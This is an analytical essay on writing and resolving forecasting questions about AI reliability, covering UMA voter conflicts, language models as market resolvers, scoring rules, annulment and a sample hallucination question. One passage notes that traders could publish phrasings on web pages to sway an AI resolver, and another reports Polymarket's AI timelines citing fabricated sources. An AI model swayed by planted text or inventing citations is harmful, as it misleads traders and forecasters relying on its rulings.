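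Much more money is at stake on Polymarket. In *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) investigated the UMA voters for the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Chepkova's summary of the newspaper's analysis, at least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. In most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power, so a few owners could decide the result.

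Barron's (2026) found conflicts far more often. It examined a random sample of 50 predictions that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, some voters had active bets on the market, and all of those voters chose the side they had bet on. The two publications may have used different samples or different ways of linking voters to accounts. Both counts would miss a voter who traded through an untraceable account.

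The match between votes and bets doesn't prove dishonesty, because someone who sincerely reads the rules as requiring a "No" would both buy "No" shares and vote "No". Stronger evidence would come from disputes in which voters with bets favoured one side and voters without bets favoured the other. One voter, known as Scout, defended voting with money at stake, saying that people without it spend five minutes at most on research. That may be true, but a financial interest can also lead someone to look only for evidence that supports their bet. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

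Whoever controls the resolution source can also have a conflict of interest. A Polymarket question on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. *Mantic Monday* recounts that hours before the resolution, the maps changed to show a Russian advance that hadn't happened. Polymarket resolved the question yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the edit unapproved and dismissed a staff member. In a question about AI, the person with the conflict might be an employee of the developer or the testing company who can influence a published score. The criteria can reduce this risk by requiring a second source, or a few days' delay so that others can check the result.

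### Language models as resolvers

A language model used as the resolver owns no shares, costs little to run, and can read every document in a dispute. Before trading starts, the market's operators could name the exact version of the model, publish the prompt, and specify which sources the model may read and how many times to run it, so that no one could add a convenient rule after the event. Traders could also test the resolver on invented cases to see how it treats edge cases before they bet.

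Fixing the model version creates other problems. The company that provides it may withdraw it before the deadline. A trader who can test the model repeatedly may also find phrasings that sway it and publish them on web pages for it to read. Limiting the model to a fixed list of sources makes this harder, although the altered map shows that a reputable source can fail too.

One system that uses language models to write and resolve forecast questions resolves about 95% of them correctly, by its developers' estimate. They also estimate that about 96% of the questions it writes are verifiable and unambiguous, so the 95% figure mostly describes easy cases. A 5% error rate matters a great deal for unlikely events. If 1,000 questions each had a 3% chance of a true yes, and the resolver were wrong 5% of the time in either direction, it would resolve about 77 of them as yes, and nearly two thirds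 of those would be mistakes.

In late 2025, 60 forecasters on Metaculus (2023) gave a 70% chance that AI would resolve the site's binary questions by 2030, and 85% by 2035. These figures imply that if it hasn't happened by 2030, there is a 50% chance it will by 2035. The forecast is partly about company policy, because Metaculus could keep its human resolvers after models became good enough to replace them.

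A model that gathers evidence can cite fabricated sources, as an investigation of Polymarket found in August 2026. The site displays AI-written news timelines beside its markets. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism downloaded more than 65,000 entries from 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that the Associated Press confirmed that 353 web addresses cited as its stories weren't authentic. One accompanied an announcement that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president, which never happened. The count includes only links attributed to the AP, so it is a minimum for false citations and doesn't give an overall error rate.

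Polymarket labels the timelines experimental and says they play no role in resolution. In May, one timeline reported that the *Financial Times* had announced a deal between the United States and Iran, but the link led to a pro-Russian site that had turned the newspaper's cautious report of progress into a completed agreement. A model that resolved the market from the same search results could have paid out on a deal that didn't exist.

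Asking such a model whether hallucination is solved is circular. If it answers yes and cites a study that it invented, the citation is evidence that hallucination is not solved. Someone therefore has to check the citations, which is the work the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

The circularity is less severe if the model only compares answers with official records that people have selected. Its mistakes still affect the measured rate. Suppose a grading model misses 20% of false answers and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones:

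| True share of false answers | Share the grader reports |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8% |
| 2% | 3.6% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 0% | 2.0% |

The grader is accurate enough to assess a poor chatbot but not a very good one. If the threshold were 1%, even a chatbot that never made a mistake would fail. People can estimate the grader's two error rates by checking a random sample of its decisions, including answers it passed. If m is the share of false answers it misses and f the share of correct answers it flags, then:

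true rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

For a reported rate of 3.6%, this gives a true rate of about 2%. But if the grader's error rate, f, were actually 2.5%, the true rate would be about 1.4%, so whether the rate falls below a 1.5% threshold could depend on a difference of half a percentage point in f. The people checking the sample also need the official records, because a grader that learned the same false fact as the chatbot will mark the answer correct with high confidence.

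## How flawed criteria distort forecast scores

Scoring formulas treat the resolver's ruling as correct, so a disputed ruling affects a forecaster's record as much as an undisputed one.

### Two scoring rules

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the simpler of the two common formulas. The Brier score is the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome. If p is the forecast probability of a yes, and o is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no:

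Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.64 if it is no. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, which many people find confusing, so Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* rescales it into a "baseline score". A 50% forecast earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. For a yes-or-no question:

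baseline score = 100 × (log₂ P(outcome) + 1)

An 80% forecast gains 68 points if the answer is yes and loses 132 if it is no. A 99% forecast gains only 31 points more than the 80% forecast if the answer is yes, but loses 564 if it is no. This rule penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does.

Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting what they believe. For the Brier score, someone who believes the probability is q and reports p expects to score

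(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Some plausible formulas lack this property. Suppose a forecaster's score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome. Someone who knows that a die has a 17% chance of landing on six would then do better on average by saying 5%.

Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the whole time a question was scheduled to be open. If the question resolves early, forecasters get 0 for the remaining days. This rule matters for questions like "Will this be solved by 2030?", which can resolve yes on any day but no only at the end. Without it, forecasters could gain by saying 99% at the start and lowering their forecast later. In Metaculus's example, doing this instead of forecasting honestly raises the expected score from +36 to +68 without the rule, but lowers it from +56 to +48 with the rule. The drawback is that someone who correctly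 expects an early yes gets only a small score.

### Two questions about GPT-4

On June 12, 2023, three months after GPT-4 came out, Metaculus opened two questions about its successors. One was the question about a fivefold cut in hallucinations, with a deadline of June 30, 2025. In December 2024, with 47 forecasters, the community put the probability of yes at 80%. By the deadline, with 65 forecasters, it had fallen to 10%, and the question resolved no.

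The community's baseline score was −85.7, about what a constant forecast of 72% would have scored. Since the community's final forecast of 10% earned points, its earlier forecasts must have been above 72% for much of the time. For example, a forecast of 80% until late January 2025 and 10% from then on would also have scored about −86.

Metaculus also gave the community a peer score of +14.9. This score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question, so individual forecasters did even worse on average. This is normal, because a median is less erratic than most of the forecasts that go into it.

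The other question, *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), asked for a date and drew 49 forecasters, whose median forecast was November 16, 2024. In August 2024, Metaculus resolved it to May 13, 2024, presumably because of GPT-4o, which was in service by that day. OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT on model GPT-4o (API not impacted)* (2024) records engineers fixing a fault in GPT-4o that evening.

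Forecasters were therefore too optimistic about "5x less" and too pessimistic about "significantly". The interpretation of the second miss depends on when they settled on November. If they did so before GPT-4o came out, their forecast was simply six months too late. If November was still their median in August, they had been using GPT-4o for three months without concluding that it resolved the question, which would suggest that the criteria were unclear.

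The measure may also have changed. One web address for the question contains "2x less" and another contains "80 accuracy", although the title now mentions neither. These are different standards. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini would pass a test of halving o4-mini's errors but fail one of beating its accuracy. The addresses don't show when the wording changed. A change before anyone forecast would have done no harm, but a later one would mean that early and late forecasters answered different questions.

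### Bad wording or bad forecasting?

A weakness of the fivefold question was that it needed a figure for how often GPT-4 hallucinated at release. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world, and 29 points higher at avoiding claims that a supplied text didn't support. These gaps don't establish GPT-4's own error rate. A gap of 19 points could separate error rates of 40% and 21%, or of 24% and 5%, so a fivefold reduction from GPT-4's rate could mean reaching about 4% or 1%.

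Even so, OpenAI's models were far from a fivefold cut on the tests for which figures exist:

| Test | Earlier model | Later model | Size of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of documents (Vectara) | GPT-4: 1.8% | o3-mini-high: 0.8% | 2.3-fold |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | GPT-4o: 61% | GPT-4.5: 37% | 1.6-fold |
| Questions about people (PersonQA) | GPT-4o: 30% | o1: 20% | 1.5-fold |

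The first row comes from TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* and shows the share of summaries with at least one hallucination. OpenAI published the PersonQA rates and GPT-4o's SimpleQA rate, and Futurism reported GPT-4.5's SimpleQA rate.

Two of the rows use GPT-4o as the baseline instead of GPT-4, but the SimpleQA answer would be no with either baseline. GPT-4's error rate can't have exceeded 100%, so a fivefold cut would have required a later error rate of 20% or less. SimpleQA also exaggerates the improvement since GPT-4, because Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong.

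A lenient resolver's one argument for a yes was that the question allowed any "LLM product or API", which could include ChatGPT with web search. SimpleQA and PersonQA tested models answering from memory, but comparing ChatGPT with search to GPT-4 without it might have shown a fivefold cut.

Forecasting error is still the better explanation for most of the miss. An 80% forecast was justified only if forecasters expected a very large improvement in two years or a generous ruling, and a title that contains "5x" gives little reason to expect a generous ruling. The later drop in their forecast also fits the news about the models. In spring 2025, Futurism reported that OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini hallucinated more than the older o1 and o3-mini in the company's own tests. A clarification of the criteria could have caused a similar drop, so the timing isn't proof. One miss also doesn't show that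 the forecasters were badly calibrated, since events with a true probability of 80% fail to happen one time in five.

Forecasts about AI can also go wrong even when the questions are clearly worded. In July 2023, Open Philanthropy published an analysis of 111 AI questions on Metaculus. Of these, 69 had resolved unambiguously, and many of the others weren't due yet. Forecasters in the tournament only narrowly beat chance, despite the prize money. In Steinhardt's contest, forecasters underestimated how well the models would perform.

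### Forecasting the resolver

When a question allows two readings, a forecaster can average over them, as traders do when they price an ambiguous market. Let S be the probability that AI meets the strict standard, L the probability that it meets only the lax one, and r the chance that the resolver reads the question laxly. A system that meets the strict standard counts under either reading, so:

P(yes) = S + r × L

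Suppose a question asks whether hallucinations will be "solved", and a forecaster gives a 5% chance that they disappear and a 60% chance that they become rare without disappearing. If the resolver has a 50% chance of counting "rare" as solved, the probability of a yes is 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 35%.

Suppose two forecasters agree on all the probabilities about AI, but each sees only one reading of the question, so one forecasts 5% and the other 65%. Hallucinations then become rare but don't disappear, so the answer depends on which reading the resolver uses. The table also includes a forecaster who allows for both readings. The table's averages cover every possible outcome, using the 35% chance of a yes.

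| Forecast | Brier, strict resolver (no) | Brier, lax resolver (yes) | Average Brier | Baseline, strict resolver | Baseline, lax resolver | Average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.32 | +93 | −332 | −56 |
| 65% | 0.4225 | 0.1225 | 0.32 | −51 | +38 | −20 |
| 35% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 | 0.23 | +38 | −51 | +7 |

The first forecaster scores very well under a strict resolver, and the second scores poorly. Under a lax resolver, the second does well and the first gets one of the worst scores possible, although nothing about AI has changed. On average, the two do equally badly by the Brier score. The forecaster who said 5% does much worse by the baseline score, because its logarithm heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong.

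The forecaster who said 35% handled the ambiguity perfectly and still paid for it. If everyone had known the reading in advance, the best expected Brier score would have been 0.05 × 0.95 under the strict one and 0.65 × 0.35 under the lax one, or about 0.14 on average. Not knowing raises it to 0.23. The increase is

r(1 − r) × L²

which here is 0.09. It is largest when the two readings are equally likely and when the outcome will probably fall between the two standards. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so the ambiguity makes a well-informed forecaster look almost ignorant.

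The ruling can also affect how prize money is divided. In its tournaments, Metaculus adds up each person's peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the squares of the totals. Suppose our first two forecasters each have 100 points from other questions, and everyone else on this question is split evenly between their forecasts of 5% and 65%. A strict ruling moves the first to about 150 points and the second to about 50, so the first receives nine times as much money. A lax ruling makes the first forecaster's total negative, so they receive nothing.

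The same formula limits how much ambiguity could have raised the 80% forecast about GPT-4's successors. Suppose forecasters gave a genuine fivefold cut a 20% chance and were sure that OpenAI would at least make a smaller improvement that a lax resolver would accept. To reach 80%, they would have needed to think the resolver was 75% likely to be lax.

### What annulment removes

Annulling an ambiguous question spares forecasters an unlucky score, but the possibility of annulment changes what their forecasts mean.

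Suppose a forecaster thinks a question has a 10% chance of resolving yes, a 50% chance of resolving no and a 40% chance of annulment. The expected score is:

0.1 × score if yes + 0.5 × score if no + 0.4 × 0

The last term is the same whatever the forecast, so the forecaster can ignore it. The best report is the probability of a yes given that the question isn't annulled:

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

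A market that refunds every trade after an annulment gives the same result, because buyers gain or lose money only if the question isn't annulled. Anyone who reads the 17% as the chance of a yes will overestimate that chance, and the error can be much larger. If the chances were 10% yes, 10% no and 80% annulled, an honest forecaster would report 50%.

Annulment changes which questions remain in a track record. Suppose that out of 100 questions, 10 resolve yes, 50 resolve no and 40 are annulled. A forecaster who said 17% every time looks well calibrated on the remaining 60. But the 40 annulled questions aren't a random sample. If the questions are about AI failures, the annulled ones are likely to be cases in which the failure became rarer without going away. Because annulled questions aren't scored, a forecaster who gave each of those 40 a 90% chance gets the same score as one who gave them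 5%, provided their other forecasts match.

The remaining questions may also be easier to forecast, because questions are least likely to be annulled when the result is far from the threshold, and such results are usually easier to foresee. Scores based on these questions will therefore tend to make all forecasters look more skilled than they are.

### Half marks

Some forecasters deal with outcomes in the middle by giving partial credit. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, includes about ten predictions for the following year, and its authors grade the previous year's in public. They had graded 69 by 2026. Their headline accuracy is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if partial hits earn half a point:

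| Predictions made in | Hits | Partials | Misses | Accuracy, partials worth 0 | Worth half | Worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 2025 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| All years since 2018 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% | 67% |

The 2025 predictions scored much worse than the previous year's, somewhat worse, or exactly as well, depending on how much credit partial hits receive. A partial hit is a prediction that was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for instance by naming the wrong company or a threshold that the result approached but didn't cross. Those conditions make a prediction testable, so generous partial credit can remove the benefit of wording it precisely.

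The report never edits a prediction after publication, gives a reason for each verdict, and tells readers to treat the partials with suspicion. It also argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because many of its predictions are about unlikely events. That is fair, but without probabilities nobody can tell how good a 48% hit rate is, because it would be excellent for events that had a 10% chance and very poor for events that had a 90% chance.

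If forecasts had probabilities attached, a resolver could give partial credit by setting the outcome o to 0.5 for a partial hit and applying the Brier formula as usual. The best forecast would then be the probability of a full hit plus half the probability of a partial one. In the hallucination example, that is 35% again, but this time the resolver doesn't have to pick a reading. However, the figure would be the average grade the forecaster expects rather than the probability of an event.

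Graders also have to decide what deserves partial credit. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor grades public claims in words. She gives "False, but close" to a claim that models at the level of OpenAI's o3 could run on modest hardware by the third quarter of 2025. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, reached about that level one quarter late. She gives "False in the relevant sense" to the March 2025 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, because she doesn't consider the number of lines a relevant measure. Her view is sensible, but the forecast didn't specify a measure, and a grader who counted lines might have reached a different verdict.

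### Cotra's verdicts on her own forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, graded ten of her own forecasts in August 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). In January, she had chosen two tasks in each of five areas, one that she gave AI an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave a 20% chance.

Some verdicts were simple. AI systems had solved the hardest problem at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad, which Cotra had put at 80%. None had come near organising a 100-guest wedding, which she had put at 20%. Three others were doubtful:

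- **A child's birthday party (80%).** Cotra asked two AI models to help with the grading. Anthropic's Fable thought an AI had probably organised such a party without anyone documenting it, while OpenAI's Sol thought the task probably hadn't been done. Cotra leaned towards Sol but called the result unclear.
- **A simple computer game made from a one-paragraph prompt (80%).** Both models thought this had probably happened. Cotra suspected that people had given the AI more help than that, but that a good setup could manage without it.
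- **A paper worthy of a top mathematics journal (20%).** AI had proved new theorems, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain them well enough to write the paper. She judged the forecast "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly had the mathematics in mind.

Cotra's average Brier score depends heavily on whether the party, the game and the paper count as done. Suppose the year had ended on the day of the review, with two of the ten tasks clearly done and five not done. If the party and the game count but the paper doesn't, the score is 0.10, which is very good. If only the paper counts, it is 0.28, which is worse than answering 50% every time. Counting all three gives 0.16, and counting none gives 0.22.

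Cotra graded her own forecast, and her decision to count the paper turned a forecast that was on course to succeed into a miss. That is the opposite of the leniency people usually worry about in self-graders. But a forecaster may want things besides a good score. Counting the paper supports Cotra's conclusion that AI reached these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, and an outside judge would have no interest in supporting that conclusion. On the other hand, only Cotra knows what she had in mind in January, which is a reason to write down a forecast's purpose when making it.

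### How much a track record can show

A forecaster needs many resolved questions before luck stops mattering much. If someone's 80% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, there is still a 17% chance that at least eight out of ten will come true, making the forecaster look well calibrated. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities contain a good deal of random error would beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

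Few people have made 50 forecasts about AI failures and seen them all resolve. The State of AI Report's breakdown of predictions by topic includes only three about safety, two of which were correct. Questions about AI failures also overlap. If chatbots start to check every claim against the web, a dozen hallucination questions may resolve yes together, and a forecaster who foresaw this single change will seem to have been right 12 times. For this reason, Metaculus gives closely related questions less weight in its tournaments. Cotra noticed the same problem with two of her tasks, a four-minute video and a ten-minute film, which she thought were too close together.

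The choice of questions can also distort scores. Cotra points out that she picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Failures that are easy to specify are probably also easier to fix. Invented citations, for example, are easy to count and easy for developers to train away, while misleading omissions are hard to measure or fix. A record based on well-specified questions could therefore make AI reliability seem to improve faster than it does. Taylor notes a different bias in collections of public predictions, which is that people who make striking claims about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive.

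Track records are most dependable for comparing people who forecast the same questions over the same period. These forecasters faced the same difficulties, and if they understood the wording in the same way, an odd ruling can't explain why one gave a higher probability than another. Metaculus' "spot" scores also help on long questions, because they count only the forecast standing at one set moment. For both GPT-4 questions, that moment was June 14, 2023, two days after the questions opened, so a spot score would measure foresight without credit for later updates.

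A score alone can't show whether a forecaster understood the technology. A good record on these questions is evidence of skill at predicting rulings under particular criteria, and a bad one may come from reading a single word differently. Anyone who publishes a record can check how much the wording matters by scoring the doubtful questions under both a strict and a lax ruling. If one forecaster beats another under both, the lead isn't due to the wording of those questions. Cotra's ten forecasts fail this test against a rival who says 50% to everything, because her score could be above or below the rival's 0.25, depending on the rulings.

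## A procedure for writing the question, with three examples

A writer can prevent many disputed rulings by settling seven things in this order: the question's purpose, the failure, the system, the threshold, the source, the dates and the resolver. Suppose a consumer group tells people to check every factual answer a chatbot gives them, and wants to know whether people will still need to do this in 2028.

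### From a purpose to a definition

The group should first work out which answer would change its advice. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a method for this. The writer breaks a broad issue into the factors that drive it, then looks for "signals", specific events or figures that show how each factor is changing. The signals become the forecast questions. Here, the issue is whether people can rely on chatbots, which depends on how often chatbots are wrong, how often people notice, and how much harm the unnoticed errors do. A question about error rates covers only the first factor. If chatbots improve and people stop checking them, the remaining errors could do more harm than before, so the group might also want a question about how many users open the sources a chatbot cites.

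The next step is to define the failure. In the US intelligence tournament, the government asked whether construction would begin on a canal through Nicaragua, without defining "construction". Warren Hatch, chief executive of the forecasting company Good Judgment, says in an interview in Thoman's *The Science and Skill of Superforecasting* that someone put a golden shovel in the ground and nothing more happened, so the answer depended on whether a ceremony counted as construction.

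Metaculus recommends giving examples, and borderline cases are the most useful. For the consumer group, an invented phone number counts as a failure, and so does an opening time that was correct last year but has since changed. A story the user asked for doesn't count, and neither does "I don't know".

*how to write forecasting questions*, by someone who has made nearly 200 prediction markets, uses a template that states separately when a market resolves yes, no and N/A. It acknowledges that the "no" condition may sound redundant, but writing it out can expose gaps. If yes means "under 1% of answers are false" and no means "over 1% are false", the criteria don't cover a result of exactly 1% or the case where nobody runs the test.

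Metaculus' checklist for approving questions advises against criteria that depend on someone using particular words, such as whether a losing candidate concedes an election. People under pressure choose vague words, and forecasters then argue about what they meant. The question "Will OpenAI say it has solved hallucinations?" has this weakness.

The third step is to name the system and say what happens to the question if the company renames or withdraws it. The title must make neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria, an item on Metaculus' checklist. "Will chatbots stop making things up?" is much too strong a title for a test of one company's free product.

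### Numbers, sources and dates

The writer should choose the measure before the threshold. Good Judgment asked four AI models to draft questions about Russia's war in Ukraine (Adler, 2025, *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*). Claude set a 50% threshold for sanctions without specifying how to quantify them, and Gemini assumed that exact casualty figures would be available. Adler, who leads Good Judgment's question team, expects the models to improve, but a person can easily make the same mistakes.

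The sample also needs to be large enough for the threshold to allow a few errors. If the test has 3,000 answers and allows 20 errors, a chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5% passes about 92% of the time, while one with a true rate of 1% passes less than 4% of the time.

The writer next chooses the source. A person checked 100 questions from the question-writing system that Bosse and colleagues built and found three that needed annulment because data were missing. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources didn't publish the required figure for the other two. A writer can prepare for interrupted data collection with a fallback, and can avoid choosing a source that doesn't publish the figure by finding a past value there before naming that source.

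The criteria should also state whether the source or the truth decides the outcome if they differ. By default, Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer and that the named source is only a means of finding it. A writer who wants the source's figure to count even if it later proves wrong has to say so.

Dates should be absolute, with a time zone, because readers may not know when a period like "within two years" began. A test of an AI system needs at least three dates: when the testers use the system, when they must publish, and when corrections stop counting. The last date should not be so late that the answer is useless. Adler criticises Grok's draft questions because many could be resolved only long after the fighting had ended.

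The last decision is who resolves the question and how they handle unclear cases. Hatch says that the head of Good Judgment's question team, a trained lawyer, attaches something like a small contract to each question, which sets out how the question will resolve in various circumstances. Hatch also says that almost none of the company's questions failed that year.

For a test with thousands of answers, the resolver can count the disputed answers first as errors and then as correct, and have a panel vote on them only if the two counts lead to different outcomes. If 20 errors are allowed and the testers find 15 clear errors and four disputed ones, the question resolves yes either way. With 18 clear errors and four disputed ones, the total could exceed 20, so the panel has to decide.

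### Testing the draft

Before publishing a question, the writer can find out whether other people read it the same way. One method is to invent about 20 outcomes, most of them close to the boundary, and ask five people to resolve each one independently as yes, no or annulled. With five people there are ten pairs. If they split four to one, six pairs agree, and if they split three to two, four pairs agree. Suppose all five agree on 14 outcomes, split four to one on four, and split three to two on two:

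average agreement = (14 × 100% + 4 × 60% + 2 × 40%) ÷ 20 = 86%

That agreement rate is less impressive than it may sound, because if half the rulings are yes and half no, two people who ignored the question would still agree half the time. The six outcomes that divided the readers are more useful than the average. The writer can ask each reader which words led to their ruling, rewrite those words, and test the new wording on new outcomes with new readers.

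Readers can judge loosely worded claims very differently. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports how volunteers graded 172 predictions from futurist Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on a scale from true to false. In one group of nine volunteers, 42% of the grades were true or weakly true. In a second group, only 30% were. The second group may have been stricter or done different research, so wording may not be the whole explanation, but a forecaster's record shouldn't depend so heavily on who grades it.

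Language models can do a first round with little effort. When Bosse and colleagues had three AI agents resolve 1,499 questions, the agents disagreed on 131 (8.7%), although every question had passed an automated check for ambiguity. Two of the agents used the same model and identical instructions but still disagreed on 70 questions. Some disagreement is therefore noise, so a writer should run each agent more than once before concluding that the question's wording is at fault.

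Agreement between models doesn't prove that the text is clear, either, because agents that all tend not to annul questions will agree even when the criteria have failed. The three agents never annulled a question, but the human check suggests that about 4% needed it, which would be around 60 of the 1,499 questions. Metaculus' historical annulment rate is higher, at about 8%.

The writer should also apply the draft to today's models, as if the deadline had arrived. The consumer group could put 300 questions to a current chatbot, at a tenth of the cost of the full test. If the chatbot already passes easily, the threshold is too low. If checkers find 12 clear errors and disagree about 15 more answers, revising the definition is more urgent than revising the threshold.

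A final check is to list the ways the question could resolve yes while the problem plainly remains, or resolve no even though the problem has been solved. For example, a draft might ask, "Will any OpenAI model have an error rate below 1% on a public test of factual accuracy by June 2028?"

| Yes, but people still get false answers | No, but people rarely get false answers |
|---|---|
| The model learned the test's answers in training | The answer key is wrong on 2% of the questions |
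| The model declines nearly every question | The test covers obscure facts that few people ask about |
| The model that passes is one that few people use | OpenAI stops publishing results |

The list should include deliberate interference. *types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a Polymarket question about how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Deleted tweets reduced the count, so someone paid him during a live stream and promised more if he deleted many. He did, and several traders made over $10,000. For a question about AI, the writer should ask who could change the measured result, and how cheaply.

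### Families of questions

Careful wording will not close all of these gaps. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends a portfolio of questions because of the trade-off between rigour and relevance, and adds that a rigorous answer to a large policy question may come decades too late to act on. For example, to find out whether the United States is declining as a world power, Metaculus suggests asking about its GDP ranking, the dollar's status as a reserve currency, and the federal debt.

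The consumer group could ask about several thresholds, several measures, and one expert judgment:

| Question about the same chatbot in June 2028 | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Will it make at most 100, at most 20 or at most 5 errors in 3,000 answers? | Shows how far forecasters expect it to improve |
| What share of its errors could cost a user money or harm their health? | Separates trivial errors from serious ones |
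| What share of its cited sources support what it says? | Shows whether users can check it |
| Will at least four of five reference librarians, after reading 300 of the answers, say that most people can rely on it without checking? | Asks the group's real question directly |

Forecasts for several thresholds together give more information than a forecast for any one of them. If forecasters give a 90% chance to at most 100 errors, 40% to at most 20 and 10% to at most 5, their forecasts imply a 50% chance of 21 to 100 errors. Someone who gives "at most 5" a higher probability than "at most 20" has made a mistake, which the question writer can point out.

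The librarians' question is less precise, and forecasters have to guess how the librarians will judge. But a low error count isn't enough for a yes if the remaining errors are dangerous. *types of specification problems in forecasting* similarly suggests that when a writer can't find precise wording that captures what matters, some ambiguity and a trusted arbiter may be better. If forecasters give a 70% chance to at most 20 errors but only 20% to the librarians' approval, they evidently expect the error count to leave out something the librarians care about.

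Precise criteria can also become so long that forecasters stop reading them. Metaculus recommends in its checklist removing any complication that doesn't make a question more insightful. Splitting one long question into four short ones helps, but four questions need more forecasters.

A writer can decide how many questions to include in a family by estimating what share of them will fail to measure what they were meant to. Someone who expects a quarter of them to fail this way shouldn't rely on just one. Regular reviews can help the writer and the forecasters notice which questions have this problem or no longer make sense. Carlini, for example, planned to email survey participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to show how their predictions were doing.

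### Measuring how informative a question is

In the Forecasting Research Institute study *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to choose forecast questions. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each named events that would substantially change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecast questions.

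They then measured how much each answer would be worth. A question is informative if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecaster's mind about the larger issue. The study expresses this as the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer is expected to remove. Suppose a forecaster gives some disaster a 10% chance and considers two questions:

| | Chance of a yes | Chance of disaster after a yes | After a no | Uncertainty removed |
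|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moderate warning sign | 20% | 30% | 5% | 14% |
| A dramatic warning sign | 1% | 90% | 9.2% | 6% |

The dramatic event would be much more alarming, but it will almost certainly not happen, so the forecaster expects to learn less from asking about it.

Eight superforecasters first judged all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each, and later spent around 20 minutes on each question in a shorter list. The researchers compared 13 of their questions with ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, the study's were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' (p = .025, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 40). Among later questions the ratio was eleven, but the result wasn't statistically significant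 (p = .10).

The highest-rated question for 2030 came from an interviewee's worry about people losing control of their lives to automated administration. It resolves yes if, for example, AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze the assets of at least 1% of its population for over a year. Knowing the answer would reduce the superforecasters' uncertainty by only 3.55% on average. The best platform question would reduce it by 0.28%, so "nine times as informative" compares small reductions.

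The comparison also favoured the study's questions. Most of the 13 had already passed a screening for informativeness, partly by the same eight people, while the researchers chose the platform questions for their popularity. Popular questions often interest people for their own sake, and nobody wrote these to be informative about extinction. The highest-rated 2030 question owed much of its rating to one person's strong opinion, and without it the average for the study's 2030 questions would fall by about a third.

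The eight superforecasters put the chance of extinction at about 0.25% on average. Eleven experts who thought it far more likely ranked several questions very differently. How informative a question is therefore depends on who wants the answer. Forecasters often struggled to make their conditional estimates consistent, and nobody yet knows whether they will change their minds as they predicted.

A question writer can use the main idea for much less money. McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews, with only one or two questions from each. The consumer group could ask its own advisers which result would make them withdraw the advice to check every answer. If no error rate would persuade any of them to, a precise question about error rates isn't worth the money.

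### Hallucination in a consumer assistant

**In a test from June 5 to June 11, 2028 (UTC), will the free version of ChatGPT make errors in 20 or fewer of its answers to 3,000 everyday factual questions?**

- **Purpose.** The question is about whether ordinary users can rely on factual answers without checking them.
- **Failure.** An answer is an error if it contains an untrue claim that either answers the question or supports the answer. The facts on the day of the test decide what is true. Invented sources, wrong sums and outdated facts count. Opinions, omissions and spelling mistakes don't. A hedged claim counts if the answer presents it as more likely true than not.
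- **System.** Testers use the free product on OpenAI's website, with new US accounts and default settings. ChatGPT may search the web if it chooses to. If OpenAI has renamed the product, its successor counts.
- **Sample.** During the test week, a computer draws questions in English at random from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Two editors replace any that nobody could check, before ChatGPT sees them. Testers ask each question once, in a new chat.
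- **Grading.** Two fact-checkers research every answer separately. A third decides when they disagree.
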